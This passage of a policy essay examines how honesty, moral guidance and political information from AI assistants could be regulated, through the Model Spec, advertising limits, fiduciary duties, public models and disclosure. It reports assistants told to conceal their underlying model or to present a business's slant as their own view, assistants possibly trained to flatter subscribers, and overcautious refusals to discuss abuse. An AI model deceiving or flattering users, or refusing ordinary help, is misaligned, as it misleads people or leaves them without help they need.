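| Cross-subsidy or public provision | The developer, or a public body | Better-off customers, or taxpayers | Political information |
| An open market with disclosure | Customers | Customers and advertisers | The choice between moral or political outlooks |

### The minimum that developers promise

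OpenAI's Model Spec contains something like a fixed minimum, but honesty is not among its firmest rules. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) puts the ban on pursuing revenue at the "root" level, which nobody can override, but makes the rule against lying a default, which a user or business customer can explicitly set aside. Unless they do, the rule also forbids withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth", so it should stop an assistant from keeping quiet about a fatal flaw in a business plan.

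The two kinds of override differ in how likely the user is to know about them. A user who asks for invented statistics for a satirical article knows that they are invented, but when a business gives the instruction, its customers may not know about it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its chatbot, Fred, to conceal that it runs on GPT-4, and the reply OpenAI approves for a user who asks is that Fred isn't sure. In another, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model then gives that view as its own, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

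OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception, and the company can act against a developer's account. One reason it gives for allowing developers so much freedom is that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". That is plausible for restrictions people notice, such as a recipe app's refusal to discuss sport, but much less so for a slant they can't see.

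People who use ChatGPT directly have stronger protection. OpenAI says that personalisation in ChatGPT should never override anything above the lowest level of the Spec, except to comply with the law. In March 2026, it described this as a commitment never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT. The minimum protection therefore depends on which app someone uses, and a free ChatGPT user has a promise that someone paying for another company's app built on the same model may lack.

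The October 2026 version keeps this structure. Mowshowitz compared the two texts and found the same main commitments and fundamentally the same ranking of instructions. Newsroom America summarises the new value of honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, but that most rules remain defaults. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

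Anthropic has a comparable document, a constitution for Claude. The version it published in January 2026 makes honesty nearly an absolute limit. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A business customer may find it harder to switch off a trait than to override a default, but outsiders can test more easily whether a model follows a rule than whether it has a good character.

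Either company can withdraw what it has promised. In October 2026 OpenAI moved its rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the root level, which nobody can override, to a default that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. OpenAI can make such changes without outside consent, because its staff approve the final text and the public can only comment.

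OpenAI points out that a published document at least forces it to make changes openly. The company could also write the minimum into its contracts, so that a user it misled could sue. A legislature could adopt a narrow rule for every developer that only the person receiving an answer may waive the requirement that it be honest. The rule would still allow fiction and satire, since users request them. It would prohibit some of what businesses now ask of their chatbots, including Fred's reply, though Fred could still decline to answer.

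### Limits on advertising

Ji and colleagues report that in 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven large AI companies about their safeguards on advertising. Markey also introduced a bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, that would stop companies from advertising to children through chatbots. OpenAI already shows advertisements in ChatGPT only to logged-in adults, so the Act would mainly stop it from extending them to children later.

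Age is a fairly clear place to draw a line if companies can tell how old their users are. But the bill's ban on advertising wouldn't protect an adult who confides in an assistant about her marriage. A limit based on subject could, and there is a good reason for one even if advertisers never influence an answer. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said that advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation. A woman who leaves out her husband's drinking because she doesn't want it to affect the advertisements she sees will get worse advice about him. People often don't do what they say in surveys, but moral guidance depends more than most advice on details that people would rather keep private.

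Semrau's test reveals ways that advertising limits can fail. A company will respond to a limit by changing its prices and the quality of its plans, so legislators have to compare everything it offers before and after. Because of these changes, a moderate cap may serve users better than a ban. Companies might also replace advertisements with payments that the law doesn't count as advertising, such as a commission on each purchase an assistant arranges. Even a ban would leave companies with an incentive to flatter subscribers so that they renew.

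### Duties of loyalty

A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to put another person's interests first, as a trustee does for a beneficiary. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating some online companies as "information fiduciaries", because people have to trust them with personal information and can't easily check what they do with it. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to a company when people tell its AI assistant about their marriages and debts.

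Such a duty would change whom the assistant serves. OpenAI compares its assistant to a conscientious employee who reports to the user or the developer, and it gives the developer's instructions priority when the two conflict. A lawyer paid by a client's employer still owes loyalty to the client. Under a similar rule, a business could limit the subjects its assistant discusses but could not instruct it to work against the user.

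Fiduciary duties suit moral guidance because they govern how an adviser treats someone without specifying what is right. A rabbi and a secular counsellor can both owe loyalty to the same woman and give her different advice. For an AI company, the duty could include not training an assistant to soften its judgements to keep subscribers. Regulators would have to look for this across many conversations, since one gentle answer wouldn't show that the company had done it.

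In response to Balkin's proposal, Lina Khan and David Pozen have argued that directors already owe duties to shareholders, which conflict with loyalty to users if the company profits from users' data. The objection is strong against companies that depend on advertising. It is weaker if it is clear in law which duty comes first, since companies already have to obey many laws that reduce their profits.

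Fear of lawsuits could also lead companies to make their assistants overly cautious. A company might have its assistant refuse to discuss a violent relationship and refer the user to a professional she can't afford. By Semrau's standard, that could leave her worse off than imperfect advice would. A duty to take reasonable care, with some protection for honest mistakes, would reduce this risk.

Loyalty to the user is a poor basis for deciding what political information an assistant should give. A good lawyer argues the client's side, and an assistant with a similar fiduciary duty might give a committed socialist arguments for socialism on the grounds that they serve her best. But her vote also affects other citizens. Journalists and teachers are a better model because they owe accuracy to the public as well as to whoever pays them.

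### Subsidy and public provision

A minimum standard and a duty of loyalty govern how an assistant behaves, but they don't give anyone access to one. In a cross-subsidy, some customers pay more than their service costs so that others can pay less or nothing. AI companies already do this when subscriptions help fund a free plan, but they decide how generous to be and can stop at any time. A law could require each company to offer a basic free service, or it could tax the companies to fund vouchers. Vouchers would let poorer users choose their own assistant, though companies would still design assistants to meet demand.

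Public institutions can also build a model themselves, without having to please advertisers or keep subscribers. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a language model called Apertus. They published its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), training data and methods, so outsiders can investigate whether somebody slanted its training, which they can't do with ChatGPT.

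Political information has the best claim to public money, because each voter has little reason to pay for it and everybody benefits when others are well informed. But public provision is also most dangerous here, because a government that funds the main source of answers about its own record will be tempted to influence them, perhaps only by appointing sympathetic managers or delaying a budget. The US government's rules on "woke" AI show that politicians already want to influence how the models the government buys discuss disputed subjects.

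Releasing a model openly offers some protection, because neither the university that made it nor a minister can then alter the copies that other people hold. OpenAI, by contrast, can replace the model behind ChatGPT for everyone. But openness doesn't keep later sellers honest, since anybody can take an open model and instruct it to favour one party.

Governments could reduce the risk by funding source material instead of an assistant. An independent electoral body could publish the text of each ballot measure, estimates of its cost and statements written by both campaigns, in a form every assistant could use. Officials would still choose the estimates, but people could check an assistant's answer against the published material.

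A public assistant would also probably be worse than commercial ones, because leading companies spend far more on their models than a university can, and an assistant that few people want to use won't inform many voters. If better-off citizens rely on commercial assistants, they may lose interest in funding the public one, as Satz fears with schools. Moral guidance is a poor candidate for public provision because few people would want a ministry's advice on whether to forgive their father, and a government that advised millions of people on such questions would have a kind of influence that no liberal society should want.

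### An open market with disclosure

The mildest alternative still lets customers choose but requires companies to tell them more. It largely avoids the double bind because it takes no product off the market. It also suits people who knowingly choose an assistant with a religious or political outlook.

Companies already disclose a good deal about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI has placed the Model Spec in the public domain, so a competitor or a regulator could adopt its wording, and has released scenarios for testing whether models comply. Constantin reports that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. Customers can use these documents to compare what companies intend. But OpenAI says its Spec covers the model, not the whole product, which also includes features such as memory. A company could follow its published rules and still design a product that encourages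 people to depend on it.

The more serious gap is that users normally can't see the instructions a business gives its assistant, so they can't tell whether the business has overridden the default of objectivity. A law could require a notice whenever a business does this, with a plain description such as "this assistant argues against affirmative action". Businesses could keep the rest of their instructions secret.

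Most users would probably ignore longer disclosures, and warnings about flattery have done little to protect people from it. Consumer groups, journalists and large business customers could make better use of the disclosures by running the same tests on every assistant and publishing the results. The market would then depend less on each user's ability to judge answers about subjects she doesn't understand. But companies would still have no market incentive to fix a fault that customers knew about and liked.

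### Why the three goods need different rules

Honesty is the easiest of the three to keep from being sold. People with very different values can agree that an assistant should not mislead them, and following that rule costs companies little. It therefore makes sense to set one minimum standard of honesty for all users, including free ones, and to back it with law, because companies can revise their own promises.

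A single standard for the content of moral guidance would do more harm than good. Customers should be able to choose which moral tradition an AI adviser follows, but the company should have a duty of loyalty that forbids it from changing the adviser's verdicts to retain customers. Keeping advertisements out of these conversations would also help, unless companies responded by no longer offering free guidance. That would most hurt people with nobody else to ask, so a legislature should find out how companies would respond before banning the advertisements.

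For political information, the strongest case is for public funding of several independent sources, and for competing assistants that include the main facts on each side. A single official assistant would be worse than the present market if it gave one government control over what most voters read. Openly partisan assistants can remain available, since their users know what they are choosing.

One assistant supplies all three goods, often in the same conversation. A man who asks how to make peace with his sister after a row about immigration wants moral guidance, but the answer may also affect how he votes. Rules that apply only to certain subjects require the company to classify conversations like his, and it will sometimes make mistakes. A minimum standard of honesty applies to every subject, so it would still protect him if the company misclassified his conversation.
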